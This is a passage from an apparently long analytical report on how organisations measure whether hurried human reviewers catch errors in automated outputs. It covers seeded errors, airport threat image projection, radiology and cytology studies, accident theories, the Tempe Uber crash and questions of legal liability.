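The ICO's audit toolkit, *Human review*, tells organisations to log each override and the reason for it. A colleague can then check which overrides were right, but this check misses any errors that reviewers approved. Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO position that monitoring reports should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the system only if they also cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

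### What a time log can prove

A time log can rule out real review but cannot confirm it. If nobody can open and read a file in less than 40 seconds, a reviewer who approved it in five seconds did not read it. A reviewer who had the file open for longer may not have read it either.

The minimum time needed for a review depends on the task. In the four-month airport study by Buser and colleagues, screeners took less than four seconds per image on average and caught about 86% of the planted threats. Screeners can see all the evidence in an X-ray image on one screen, but a doctor who spent four seconds reviewing a denial could not have opened the patient's records.

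Logs also contain faults. In *Performance of X-ray baggage screeners in different work environments*, Latscha, Schwaninger and colleagues (2024) found that an airport's system had apparently recorded a screener examining up to 86 bags a minute on some days. They suspected a logging problem and discarded all days with more than 30 bags a minute. They also discarded sessions longer than 25 minutes, since some screeners might have forgotten to log out. An organisation should check for such faults before it accuses anyone of approving items unread.

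### Rechecking a sample

Many organisations have a second person recheck some of the items that the first reviewer approved. The second person misses errors too, so the count of misses is too low. To correct it, the organisation has to divide by the second reviewer's own detection rate:

**estimated misses = misses found ÷ second reviewer's detection rate**

If rechecking finds 30% of misses, the rate given earlier for cervical slides, then 12 misses found would mean about 40 in all. According to *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, that rate includes the mildest category of abnormality. For more serious abnormalities the rate was 0%, so the total number of misses can't be estimated from the number found.

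Gill gives three combinations of first and second readers that produce nearly the same result. The table works them out for 100 abnormal slides.

| First reader's true detection rate | Second reader's detection rate | Slides missed | Misses found | Apparent detection rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% | 50% | 10 | 5 | 95% |
| 80% | 25% | 20 | 5 | 94% |
| 70% | 12.5% | 30 | 3.75 | 95% |

Rechecking makes a laboratory with poor readers and worse recheckers seem as good as one with much better staff. Most American laboratories that use rechecking report detection rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies put the true rate at around 80%. Gill adds that laboratories have little incentive to recheck well. One laboratory rechecked 200,000 tests over three months and found no errors by 33 of its 65 technologists.

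Rechecking can also exaggerate misses if the second reader knows what happened later. A pathologist who knows a patient now has a serious abnormality will often find a few suspicious cells on an old slide that most colleagues would have passed. Moriarty (2012), in *For violations found in inspections, what are appropriate corrective actions?*, therefore recommends not telling the second readers which slide is in question or why they are looking at it. She concedes this is difficult in a routine laboratory.

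Laboratories in Canada and the UK have used a method that measures both readers, in which a colleague checks the slides before the main reader does. Suppose the main reader finds 80 abnormal slides, and the colleague had flagged 40 of them. The colleague's detection rate is then about 50%. If the colleague also flagged 10 abnormal slides that the main reader missed, the main reader probably missed about 20 in total, and so caught 80 of about 100. That estimate of 20 is probably too low, because slides that one person misses tend to be hard for the other as well. Two reviewers of automated outputs could use the same method on a sample, provided neither sees the other's decisions.

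### Planting known errors

Seeded errors don't need these corrections because the organisation already knows the answers. Anthropic's dangerous command was a seeded error. *Technological advances*, a review of the Welsh screening programme, reports that at least two laboratories in Wales planted known abnormal slides to test their rechecking.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested breast cancer screening at an American hospital. Over nine months they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists, who had agreed to take part. No radiologist reported recognising a planted case, and together they missed 30% of the cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a test session, where half the cases showed cancer, and missed an average of 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the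 practice had missed during normal work.

Evans and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the rarity of cancer in normal work, though the test session differed in other ways too. Whatever the cause, an organisation that relied on an announced test would have thought its radiologists much better at finding cancer than they were in normal work. With only 50 cancers, the true miss rate during normal work could be from about 19% to 44%.

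The researchers invented patient details for the planted cases and prevented official reports from being issued on them. Any organisation that plants errors needs similar precautions so that, for example, a planted denial never reaches a patient. It should also plant some correct outputs, as Evans and colleagues did with the normal mammograms, because otherwise a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

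Planting too many errors changes the behaviour the test is meant to measure. In Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats*, people watching simulated surveillance video missed about 45% of threats when there were two in two hours, but 25% when threats were more frequent. Evans and colleagues planted their cases so slowly that the share of mammograms with cancer rose only from about 0.3% to 1%. A department whose system is wrong once in 500 outputs would overestimate how many errors its reviewers normally catch if it planted errors in one output in ten.

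### How many seeds a test needs

Suppose a department wants to know whether reviewers who catch 90% of errors at a normal pace catch only 70% when hurried. It usually wants at most a 5% chance of seeing a difference when there is none, and at least an 80% chance of seeing a real one, which statisticians call 80% power. If *p* and *q* are the two detection rates and *m* is their average, the number of seeds for each pace is:

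**seeds = [1.96 × √(2m(1 − m)) + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q))]² ÷ (p − q)²**

The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. With rates of 0.9 and 0.7, and an average of 0.8, the calculation is:

**(1.96 × √0.32 + 0.84 × √0.30)² ÷ 0.2² = (1.109 + 0.460)² ÷ 0.04 ≈ 61.5**

The department therefore needs 62 seeds at each pace, or 124 in all. Smaller differences take many more seeds, about 200 at each pace to tell 90% from 80% and almost 700 to tell 90% from 85%.

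In the earlier example of a department with 6,000 items a day, seeding at 1% adds 60 items and four hours of review work a day. The department reaches 62 seeds in just over a day. A single reviewer with 97 items a day sees about one seed a day, so testing that person at one pace takes three months. The formula also assumes that each seed is a separate piece of evidence, so the department needs more seeds if most of them go to a few reviewers or the same seed keeps reappearing.

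### False threats in airport X-rays

Airports have long used seeding. Threat image projection (TIP) adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows whether it was a projection. If it was, the screener examines the bag's image again without it. Besides testing screeners, the projections give them feedback and make threats seem less rare.

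Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed about 1.2 million projections shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many projections it takes to tell good screeners from poor ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners rather than chance. About 100 projections per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for comparing groups. Decisions with consequences for a screener, such as compulsory retraining, require at least 0.8, which took 214 projections on average. In the last six months of the study, 82% of screeners had seen too few projections to reach 0.8.

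Reliability fell over the four years because the average score rose to around 90%, which left little room for screeners' scores to differ. The screeners may have improved or become familiar with the images. The researchers advise airports to replace the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

In 1,184 covert tests, people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners with higher TIP scores were more likely to catch these items, but screeners caught only 79% of them overall, less than their TIP scores would suggest. An airport can therefore use TIP scores to compare screeners or months, but a score of 90% does not mean that screeners catch 90% of real threats.

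Seeding is also useless if nobody collects the results. In the 2013 fiscal year, nearly 14% of US airports submitted no TIP results to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport screening. GAO's *Aviation Security*, a report by federal auditors, says that software problems had led the TSA to turn TIP off on some new machines. The TSA also had no process for checking that every airport had reported. It issued new procedures in October 2016, according to a GAO update.

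### Isolating the effect of pace

The hospital studies were weaker because busy days may also have brought harder cases. Seeds help with this problem because, if a system inserts them at random, those that arrive in busy hours are on average as hard as those that arrive in quiet hours.

The department should compare each reviewer's busy hours with the same reviewer's quiet hours. Comparing the totals can hide the harm, as in this invented example:

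| | Seeds caught in quiet hours | Seeds caught in busy hours |
|---|---:|---:|
| More skilled reviewer | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Less skilled reviewer | 56 of 80 (70%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both | 74 of 100 (74%) | 76 of 100 (76%) |

Both reviewers' catch rates fall by 10 percentage points when they are busy, but their combined rate rises because the more skilled reviewer handles most of the errors seeded during busy hours.

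Differences in skill can be much larger than the effect of pace. Latscha and colleagues accounted for these differences when they analysed 642,035 projected threat images shown to 1,482 airport screeners. Detection fell when screeners handled more bags per minute, and it fell faster over a session when they were busy. By a rough calculation from their model, a screener's detection rate would be about 0.2 percentage points lower if their workload were one standard deviation above average, compared with about 7 points lower if their skill were one standard deviation below average. The researchers could measure workload only as an average for the whole day, which would make the effect of a short rush harder to detect, and their sessions lasted 25 minutes at most.

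The harm to a department also depends on how often reviewers have to hurry. In the four-month study by Buser and colleagues, the workload was high for only 15% of images, so preventing high workload would have made little difference overall. If hurrying lowers detection by 10 points, a department that hurries on 15% of its items loses 1.5 points overall, while one that hurries all day loses the full 10.

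To separate the effects of pace and tiredness, the department can compare how often reviewers miss errors at the same hour of the shift on busy and quiet days. If they miss errors more often in the first hour of a busy day than in the first hour of a quiet one, tiredness from that shift is an unlikely cause. If they miss errors more often in the last hour on both busy and quiet days, shorter shifts would probably help more than a lower target. Queue length needs a separate comparison, because seeing 600 waiting items may make people hurry even when nobody has set a target.

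These comparisons leave some doubt about whether working faster causes the errors, because reviewers partly choose their own pace. A distracted reviewer may both work faster and miss more. A sudden change that the reviewers did not choose, such as a new target or the loss of several colleagues, gives better evidence, especially if there is an unaffected team to compare them with.

Suppose a department raises one team's target from 50 items an hour to 60, and that team's detection rate falls from 85% to 72%. Over the same weeks, the rate for a team with no new target falls from 84% to 81%. Something else, perhaps a system update, probably lowered both teams' rates by about 3 points, which leaves a drop of 10 points attributable to the new target. This comparison needs about twice as many seeds per team and period as a simple before-and-after test, because chance affects all four detection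 rates. Detecting a 10-point effect at these rates takes about 500 seeds per team in each period.

Choosing the team at random would make the result more convincing, because managers may otherwise give the higher target to the team they think can cope. The department should also keep testing for some weeks after it withdraws a target, because people in the alien experiment who had worked under time pressure kept their hurried habits after the pressure ended.

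### How tests go wrong

Seeded errors may not look like real ones. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate a sample of 600 projected threat images. The screeners judged that 34% contained visible flaws or implausible scenes, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Screeners who learn to look for these flaws could score well and still miss real weapons.

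Planted errors in other kinds of review can be too easy in the same way. People in the annotation experiment caught far more misspelled values than errors that required knowledge of the emissions rules. A department that planted only typing errors would get a reassuring score while its reviewers missed most of the difficult ones. The system's own past mistakes are better to plant, though the department knows only about those that somebody eventually noticed.

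Reviewers may also find out which items are tests. The TSA hired a contractor to repeat covert tests that its local staff had been running at 40 airports, and screeners did worse in the contractor's tests. TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. GAO reports that some airports struggled to find testers whom the screeners would not recognise.

Telling reviewers that an item is not a test can mislead them too. Buser and colleagues warn that a screener may report a suspicious bag, learn that it contains no projected test image and wrongly assume the bag is safe. Airports can reduce this risk by running frequent covert tests with real objects.

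Detection scores can become another number that reviewers try to raise. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their TIP scores, and if a score counts only hits, a screener can raise it by reporting more bags. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, a simulation of cancer screening, adding fake targets led participants to find a larger share of the targets. But false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%, and participants became no better at telling targets from normal images. Hofer recommends measures that account for false alarms as well as hits.

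If an organisation uses the results only to punish people, it will often punish reviewers for bad luck. A reviewer who catches 80% of errors in the long run, and sees 20 seeded errors a month, will catch 13 or fewer of them in about 9% of months. In a department of 62 such reviewers, about five would fall below 70% in an average month by chance. Gill warns that laboratories discipline technologists unfairly when they compare one person's errors with everyone else's without a statistical test.

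Moriarty proposes a slower response for laboratories. After a technologist misses something that most others would have caught, the laboratory could recheck 25% of the technologist's slides instead of 10% and compare the results with those of the whole laboratory. If the problem continues, the technologist stops screening, takes a training course, and then returns with every slide rechecked for at least a month, with dismissal only after that. The comparison also protects the technologist from blame for a common problem. Retraining one person will not help if most of the department misses the same kind of seeded error on busy afternoons.

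## Investigating whether workload caused a particular error

A department may know how much hurry lowers its detection rate and still be unable to say why one particular error got through, because unhurried reviewers miss errors too. The average effect gives only a starting probability:

**share of hurried misses caused by hurry = (hurried miss rate − normal miss rate) ÷ hurried miss rate**

The five radiologists in the double-speed experiment made 6 major misses at normal speed and 16 in the same number of scans when hurried. If hurrying never helped anyone spot an abnormality, it caused about 10 of the 16. The figures don't show which 10, and with so few scans the true share could be much smaller. An investigator therefore needs evidence about the specific item, the reviewer and the hour when the error occurred. To decide where to look for that evidence, the investigator also needs some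 understanding of how accidents happen.

### Four theories of how ordinary work goes wrong

*A review of accident models and incident analysis techniques* points out that the assumptions of the theory an investigator starts with shape the analysis and then the results. The Domino model of the 1930s describes an accident as a row of falling dominoes that begins with a person's background and continues with the person's own faults and an unsafe act. An investigator who uses it will mostly find fault with the reviewer. The next four theories look more at the organisation, so an investigator who uses them may mostly find fault there instead.

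In *Human error*, Reason (2000) separates active failures from latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the patient or the machinery, such as a slip, a mistake or a broken rule. Latent conditions come from earlier decisions by designers, managers and people who write procedures. Some, such as time pressure and understaffing, make errors more likely. Others leave lasting weaknesses in an organisation's defences, such as an alarm that nobody trusts.

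Reason compares a system's defences to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes keep opening, closing and moving. Harm usually occurs only when the holes in many slices line up. The reviewer is just one slice, so after a missed error an investigator would list every check that the output passed through and explain why each one failed.

Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, describes a slower process. Work has to stay within limits of cost, workload and safety. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for ways to save effort, and both pressures move the work towards the safety limit. When one safeguard weakens, nothing visible happens, because the others still hold. A reviewer might stop opening a second document on busy days, see no harm, and soon stop opening it on quiet days too.

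An investigator should therefore compare the day of the error with records from months earlier. Comparing it only with the written procedure is less useful because staff hardly ever follow procedures exactly, which is why "working to rule" can serve as a form of strike. Rasmussen warns that after any accident it is easy to find someone who broke a rule by doing what everyone normally did.

Skipping a check usually does no harm, so people keep doing it. Hollnagel (2013), in *The ETTO Principle*, argues that people and organisations almost always trade thoroughness against efficiency, and favour efficiency when output has priority. His examples of how people justify this include "Normally OK, no need to check" and the belief that somebody else has already checked. He quotes a 1931 account of a saw operator who lost a thumb because he pushed a board with his fingers instead of the stick provided.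 The man had done this more than 1,500 times over three months without being hurt. Those earlier cuts show that it was his normal way of working, although the last one, seen alone, looks like a broken rule. An investigator should likewise look at how a reviewer handled the items that turned out fine.

Sometimes an organisation depends on workers taking shortcuts. Hollnagel describes air traffic controllers at Frankfurt who shortened a standard phrase from about 4.7 seconds to 3.0. At peak times they made more than 700 transmissions an hour, so saving one second on each freed over 11 minutes of each hour. An investigator can similarly compare the time needed to carry out every step of a review with the time the target allows. If the steps take longer, the organisation was relying on reviewers to skip some.

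A new tool may save time without giving the reviewer more time for each item. Woods (2002), in *Steering the Reverberations of Technology Change on Fields of Practice*, states a "law of stretched systems", under which organisations soon use any improvement to demand more work at a faster tempo. He quotes a review of the 1991 Gulf War, which found that commanders took equipment designed to ease the burden on its operators and used it to get more out of them. An investigator should look for the last improvement before the error and find out how the time it saved was used. The law does not always hold, though. Most of the cervical laboratories in the task force's survey stayed well below the legal workload limit for the imaging machine.

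Different theories can fit the same accident. Reason says the operators at Chernobyl committed active failures when they switched off one safety system after another, but he also blames the Soviet Union's lack of a culture of reporting problems. Rasmussen cites court reports on Chernobyl and three other disasters as evidence of a gradual drift towards danger under pressure to cut costs. None of the four theories includes a test that could rule out workload as the cause of an error, so the investigator has to add one.

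### Testing the explanation on one error

In this invented example, a doctor at an insurer signed a wrong denial at 3 p.m. on a Monday, although a specialist's letter deep in the patient's file showed that the treatment was necessary.

The investigator first has to confirm that the denial was wrong. A colleague's opinion may not be enough, because Burti, Zotti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnostic error in veterinary imaging* that two readers can share the same mistake. Later test results or the outcome of the treatment would be better evidence.

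The next step is to reconstruct the time available, the queue and the target. The doctor had 105 cases in seven working hours, or four minutes each. Handling took one of those minutes, which left three for examination, but reading the whole file takes nine. The length of the queue at 3 p.m. matters more than the day's average. The investigator should also ask what the doctor thought would happen to anyone who fell behind, because fear of missing an informal target can have more effect than a written target that isn't enforced.

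The investigator can test whether a competent colleague would have missed the letter at that pace by slipping the file into an ordinary batch for ten other doctors. As with rechecked cervical slides, the doctors must not know why they are seeing the file. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes a 1993 study in which radiologists looked again at old mammograms of women who had since been diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer on 41% of the mammograms when they did not know about the diagnosis and 75% when they did.

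It is harder to find out whether this doctor would have caught the error with more time, because the doctor now knows the answer. The investigator can check the doctor's results on seeded errors during quiet hours, or give the file to ten more colleagues with 12 minutes each. Suppose seven of the first ten miss the letter and two of the second ten do. By the formula, hurry accounts for (70 − 20) ÷ 70, or about 71%, of such misses. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time, so the investigator should also look at other errors of the same kind.

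Together, the two answers narrow down the cause:

| At the recorded pace, most colleagues would | With more time, this reviewer would | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Miss the error | Catch it | Workload |
| Miss the error | Miss it | Missing information, a poor interface, poor training throughout the department, or an error nobody could detect |
| Catch the error | Catch it | A pace too fast for this reviewer, or a momentary lapse |
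| Catch the error | Miss it | Distraction, or a gap in this reviewer's own training |

The type of error can also help separate workload from other causes. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how Kim and Mansfield classified 1,269 errors at a US Army medical centre. In 42% of them, the radiologist did not report a visible abnormality, and in another 22% the radiologist stopped looking after finding one. Hurry could contribute to either, but so could tiredness or a phone call. In 5%, the radiologist had not consulted earlier scans, which someone with more time might have done. In 2%, the patient's clinical history was inaccurate or incomplete, and looking at the scan for longer would not have corrected it.

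The insurer's doctor might have had a similar problem. If the review screen did not show the folder containing the letter, the interface explains the error better than the workload does. If the letter arrived a week after the denial, no reviewer could have caught the error on that Monday.

Finally, the investigator finds out who set the four-minute pace and what warnings they had. Rasmussen recommends mapping the decisions behind an accident at every level, from staff and managers to regulators and government. He does this for the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987. People in separate departments had made decisions about the ship's design, passenger numbers, schedules and crew working patterns to save money or time, and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

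A map for the doctor's error might include the supplier who estimated how long review would take, the executive who cut jobs based on that estimate, and the manager who set the handling time. Complaints from staff, failed tests and similar errors count as warnings only if they came before the denial. The investigation could trace causes indefinitely, so a practical place to stop is the last person who had the power to change the pace.

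### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat as the operator, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's automated driving system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never recognised her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it discarded her earlier positions, so it never predicted her path correctly. At 1.2 seconds before the impact, it determined that a collision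 was imminent, but it then delayed braking for one second in case of a false alarm and to let the operator take over.

Vasquez looked down about 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before it. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards where she had put it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to react and would probably have been able to avoid Herzberg or at least slow the car.

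Until the autumn of 2017, each test car had carried two people. One watched the road, and the other used a laptop to follow the car's path and record unusual events. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier, and gave both jobs to one person. It told investigators that this allowed it to increase the number of test cars. Woods's law describes this use of the saved time well. Other companies, including General Motors' affiliate Cruise, used two operators, according to Fortune (2019).

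| Finding | Does it support an organisational cause? |
|---|---|
| Uber removed the second operator | Yes. It took away a possible check on both the road and the first operator. |
| Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings | Yes. Regular checks could have revealed phone use. |
| Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule | Yes. It had warning of the problem. |
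| Uber switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving | Yes, but through the car's design, not the operator's workload. |
| The operator streamed a show against company rules | No. Her job did not require it. |
| The operator was not using the tablet just before the crash | No. Her extra duties were not distracting her. |
| The operator was trained, and investigators found no sign of fatigue | No. This rules out two common effects of understaffing. |

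Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the tablet moments before the crash. If she had, the crash would have been a clear example of harm from giving one person two jobs. But the tablet's records show no alerts and no input at that time. She also had no queue to clear, and she had spent only about 45 minutes of her shift driving.

Time pressure on the operator therefore does not explain the crash. Her job was more like Mackworth's long watches. She had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode, and the system usually worked. The NTSB described prolonged distraction as a typical effect of "automation complacency", which means paying too little attention to an automated system because it rarely fails. The agency concluded that Uber had not adequately recognised or effectively addressed this risk.

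Removing the second operator may still have contributed, because a colleague might have seen Herzberg or discouraged Vasquez from using her phone. This is uncertain, since the second operator's job involved looking at a laptop. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people back in each car and installed a camera system that sounded a chime if the person in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

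The comparison with colleagues is also incomplete, because an "attentive operator" is not the same as a typical Uber operator working alone. Uber could have measured how often its operators looked away by watching a random sample of recordings. But its managers usually checked recordings only after someone reported a possible violation, so the 18 cases do not show how common phone use was.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's distraction by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also listed Arizona's weak oversight of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs.

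These causes don't divide neatly into shares, because each failure can be decisive without making the other less so. Herzberg would probably have survived if Vasquez had been watching the road, and she might also have survived if Uber had left the Volvo's emergency braking on. In simulations by Volvo, the system prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

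In March 2019, eight months before the NTSB adopted its report, the Yavapai County Attorney found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. This Arizona prosecutor had taken over the case because of a possible conflict of interest in the county where the crash happened. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Her plea is consistent with the finding that her distraction was a cause, but it does not settle whether Uber's choices contributed. The decision about Uber does not settle this either, because the prosecutor had to decide the narrower question of whether the company had committed a crime.

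### The school in Minab

Investigators in Tempe had video, phone records and data from the car. Far less evidence is public about an American strike that killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, during the US-Israeli war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Palantir's AI-enabled Maven system helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) describes press reports, citing US officials, that attribute the school strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

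A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds for the whole operation. If 100 people had shared the checking equally, each could have spent nearly two and a half hours on a target. Nobody can calculate the time per item without knowing how many people checked targets and how much of the checking they had done before the war.

The reported causes also suggest different failures. If the intelligence was outdated, more time would have helped a reviewer only if they had used it to get newer images, because comparing the target with the same old file would have shown nothing wrong. If somebody ignored a warning, another person had already noticed the problem, and the investigator should ask why the warning did not stop the strike. Haste could have contributed to either failure, but the tempo alone does not show that it did.

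### Objections to organisational explanations

Warnings look obvious after an accident. Investigators of the Tempe crash knew which of Uber's many decisions had mattered, something its managers did not know in 2017. Hindsight also affects how people judge staff. Hollnagel complains that people have to be both efficient and thorough, and that others criticise them for being efficient only when the outcome is bad.

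Investigators can reduce hindsight bias by relying on what people knew beforehand. Uber, for example, had trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks and had already dismissed some for using their phones. An investigator could also ask outside managers to assess an old staffing plan without telling them about the accident, just as the insurer's other doctors examined the file without knowing about the letter. Reason adds that the exact mistake a person will make is often hard to foresee, but organisations can find and correct latent conditions before anything goes wrong.

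A more serious problem is that almost every workplace has some time pressure, so an investigator who looks for it will almost always find it. James Reason calls latent conditions inevitable. Rasmussen argues that if the immediate cause of an accident had been avoided, another would probably have set it off later. That may be true, but investigating a single accident cannot confirm or refute it.

An error made under pressure was not necessarily caused by it. If a department is short-staffed on 80% of its shifts, about 80% of its missed errors will happen on those shifts even if staffing makes no difference. To blame the staffing, an investigator has to show that reviewers miss a larger share of errors on short-staffed shifts, or that colleagues with more time catch the same error. Blaming the reviewer requires a similar test, because an investigator can nearly always find a broken rule too.

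Workload may have caused an error even if colleagues who worked just as fast made none. If hurry raises the chance of missing an error from 10% to 30%, it triples the misses, yet seven in ten hurried colleagues would still catch the error. Some colleagues may never have faced a comparable error. If one output in 500 is wrong, a reviewer with 97 items a day sees a wrong one only about once a week. Others may have taken the same shortcut and been lucky. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash, but the safe trips don't prove that the operators were watching the road.

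If nearly all the colleagues who received the same item at the same pace caught the error, workload alone does not explain the miss, however understaffed the department was. The investigator has to find out what was different about this reviewer or this moment. The difference may not be a lack of ability, since Reason observes that it is often the best people who make the worst mistakes.

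## Deciding whether the reviewer or the organisation should answer

An investigation may find that a hurried reviewer and the manager who set the pace both contributed to an error, but that does not settle who should compensate the injured person, lose a licence or face a criminal charge. Courts apply different tests to different defendants, and the same heavy workload can excuse a reviewer in one kind of case and count against them in another.

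### Who can be sued or charged

The table lists the main legal routes. It follows the general pattern of American law, but the details vary between states and countries.

| Route | What the claimant or prosecutor must show | What has to be proved about workload |
|---|---|---|
| The reviewer's own negligence | The reviewer took less care than a competent colleague would have, and this caused the harm | Nothing, though either side may use it |
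| The employer's liability for its staff | An employee was negligent while doing the job | Nothing beyond the employee's negligence |
| The organisation's own negligence | Its staffing, targets or supervision were unreasonable and caused the harm | That the pace was unsafe, that the organisation should have known, and that more time would probably have prevented the harm |
| The system maker's liability | The product was defective or its warnings were inadequate | Usually nothing, unless the claim is that the maker should have expected hurried review |
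| Criminal charges | Carelessness far worse than ordinary negligence | That the accused knew, or should have known, that the pace created a serious risk |

Other routes exist for particular relationships. The patients suing Cigna, for example, rely partly on the duties of those who run benefit plans.

In the US and Germany, a malpractice claim requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and a causal link to the injury, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Courts in both countries have moved towards asking what a competent doctor would have done with the knowledge and resources available. A doctor could argue that time is one of those resources.

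An employer is liable for its employees' negligence even if it did nothing wrong itself. The Wisconsin Court of Appeals, in *State v. Steenberg* (1998), confirmed that an employer can be liable for acts within the scope of the job even when they contradict its instructions. An insurer, for example, could not defend itself simply by saying that it had told its doctors to read every file. Employers are usually less exposed to liability when the reviewer is an independent contractor.

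Vicarious liability, which makes an employer answer for an employee's negligence, may not cover errors made in hurried review. If a reviewer persuades the court that no competent person could have caught the error in 40 seconds, the reviewer was not negligent and the employer is not vicariously liable. The injured person then has to prove that the organisation itself was negligent in allowing only 40 seconds.

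### Proving that more time would have helped

For that claim, the injured person generally has to show that adequate time would more likely than not have prevented the harm. By the formula for the share of hurried misses that hurry causes, the share exceeds one half only when:

**hurried miss rate > 2 × normal miss rate**

The studies described earlier fall on both sides of this line. In the double-speed experiment, hurry would account for about 63% of the misses made at double speed. For shifts of 67 to 90 scans in Ivanovic's department, the share is 48% if the baseline is shifts of 24 scans or fewer and 56% if it is shifts of 19 or fewer, so each side's lawyer could choose the baseline that favoured their client.

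Alexander, Waite and colleagues (2022), in *Mandating Limits on Workload, Duty, and Speed in Radiology*, wrote that research had not yet quantified how workload affects radiologists' accuracy. More figures are available now, but a defendant can still object that an average from one department proves little about one scan. Giving the same file to the reviewer's colleagues in a blind test would answer that objection better than another study. A statute can also help a claimant, because an insurer that ignored a legal duty to have each denial individually reviewed will struggle to show that its process was reasonable.

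Claims against the system's maker face a different obstacle, since the maker can reply that a qualified person was supposed to check the output. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 article about the UK and Ireland, observed that courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable. *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* adds that the cause of an error is hard to establish when nobody can see how the system reached its answer. A maker that advertised a review speed its customers could not safely sustain would be in a weaker position.

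### When speed is evidence against the reviewer

Claimants have held a heavy workload against reviewers, who might expect it to excuse them. In 2000 the radiologist Leonard Berlin described a suit over a missed breast cancer. According to Newswise, the patient alleged that her radiologist had read 162 X-rays on the day of the error, compared with published averages of 50 to 70, and her lawyer asked for punitive damages. In what appears to be the same case, the radiologist settled for $1 million, partly for fear that malpractice insurance would not cover punitive damages, according to Health Imaging's *Malpractice watchers*.

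In another case, a radiologist missed bleeding around a man's brain, and the man went home from hospital and later died. His lawyers obtained computer records showing that the radiologist had read nearly 700 images in less than seven minutes, and Health Imaging reports a $2 million settlement. The time for the whole scan would be a fairer measure than the average of about half a second per image, because one scan contains hundreds of images. Radiology Business quotes an objection that time per image is misleading because radiologists scroll through the images much as one watches a film.

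The American College of Radiology's ACR Bulletin says that no standard of care defines a reasonable time for reading a particular scan, and that nobody would probably question a radiologist's speed if there had been no error. The lack of a standard makes it harder to prove that a radiologist read too fast, but equally hard for the radiologist to prove that the employer demanded too much. *Diagnostic error and bias in the department of radiology* describes the resulting bind, in which workload makes fast reading unavoidable and plaintiffs then call it reckless.

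Jurors also see the error under much easier conditions than the reviewer did. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Berlin's observation that once somebody points out an abnormality, even laypeople can see it, and they find it hard to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A reviewer who thinks a throughput target is unsafe therefore has a reason to say so in writing before anything goes wrong, because without that record the fast approvals in the log may look like the reviewer's own choice.

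### The case for making the organisation answer

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. For errors caused by throughput pressure, this is usually the organisation. In the earlier example of 6,000 outputs a day, 20 hurried reviewers catch 36 of the 120 errors, while 62 careful ones would catch 84. If a reviewer costs $300 a day, the 42 extra reviewers would cost $12,600 a day and catch 48 more errors, or about $260 per additional error caught. If a missed error does $1,000 of harm on average, the organisation should hire them.

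A single reviewer cannot protect against errors as well as the organisation can. A reviewer who insists on working carefully finishes 97 items instead of 300, and the other 203 wait or go to colleagues, who then have even less time. Individual reviewers also see too few errors to recognise a pattern, whereas the organisation can compare thousands of items and measure how a new target affects the detection rate.

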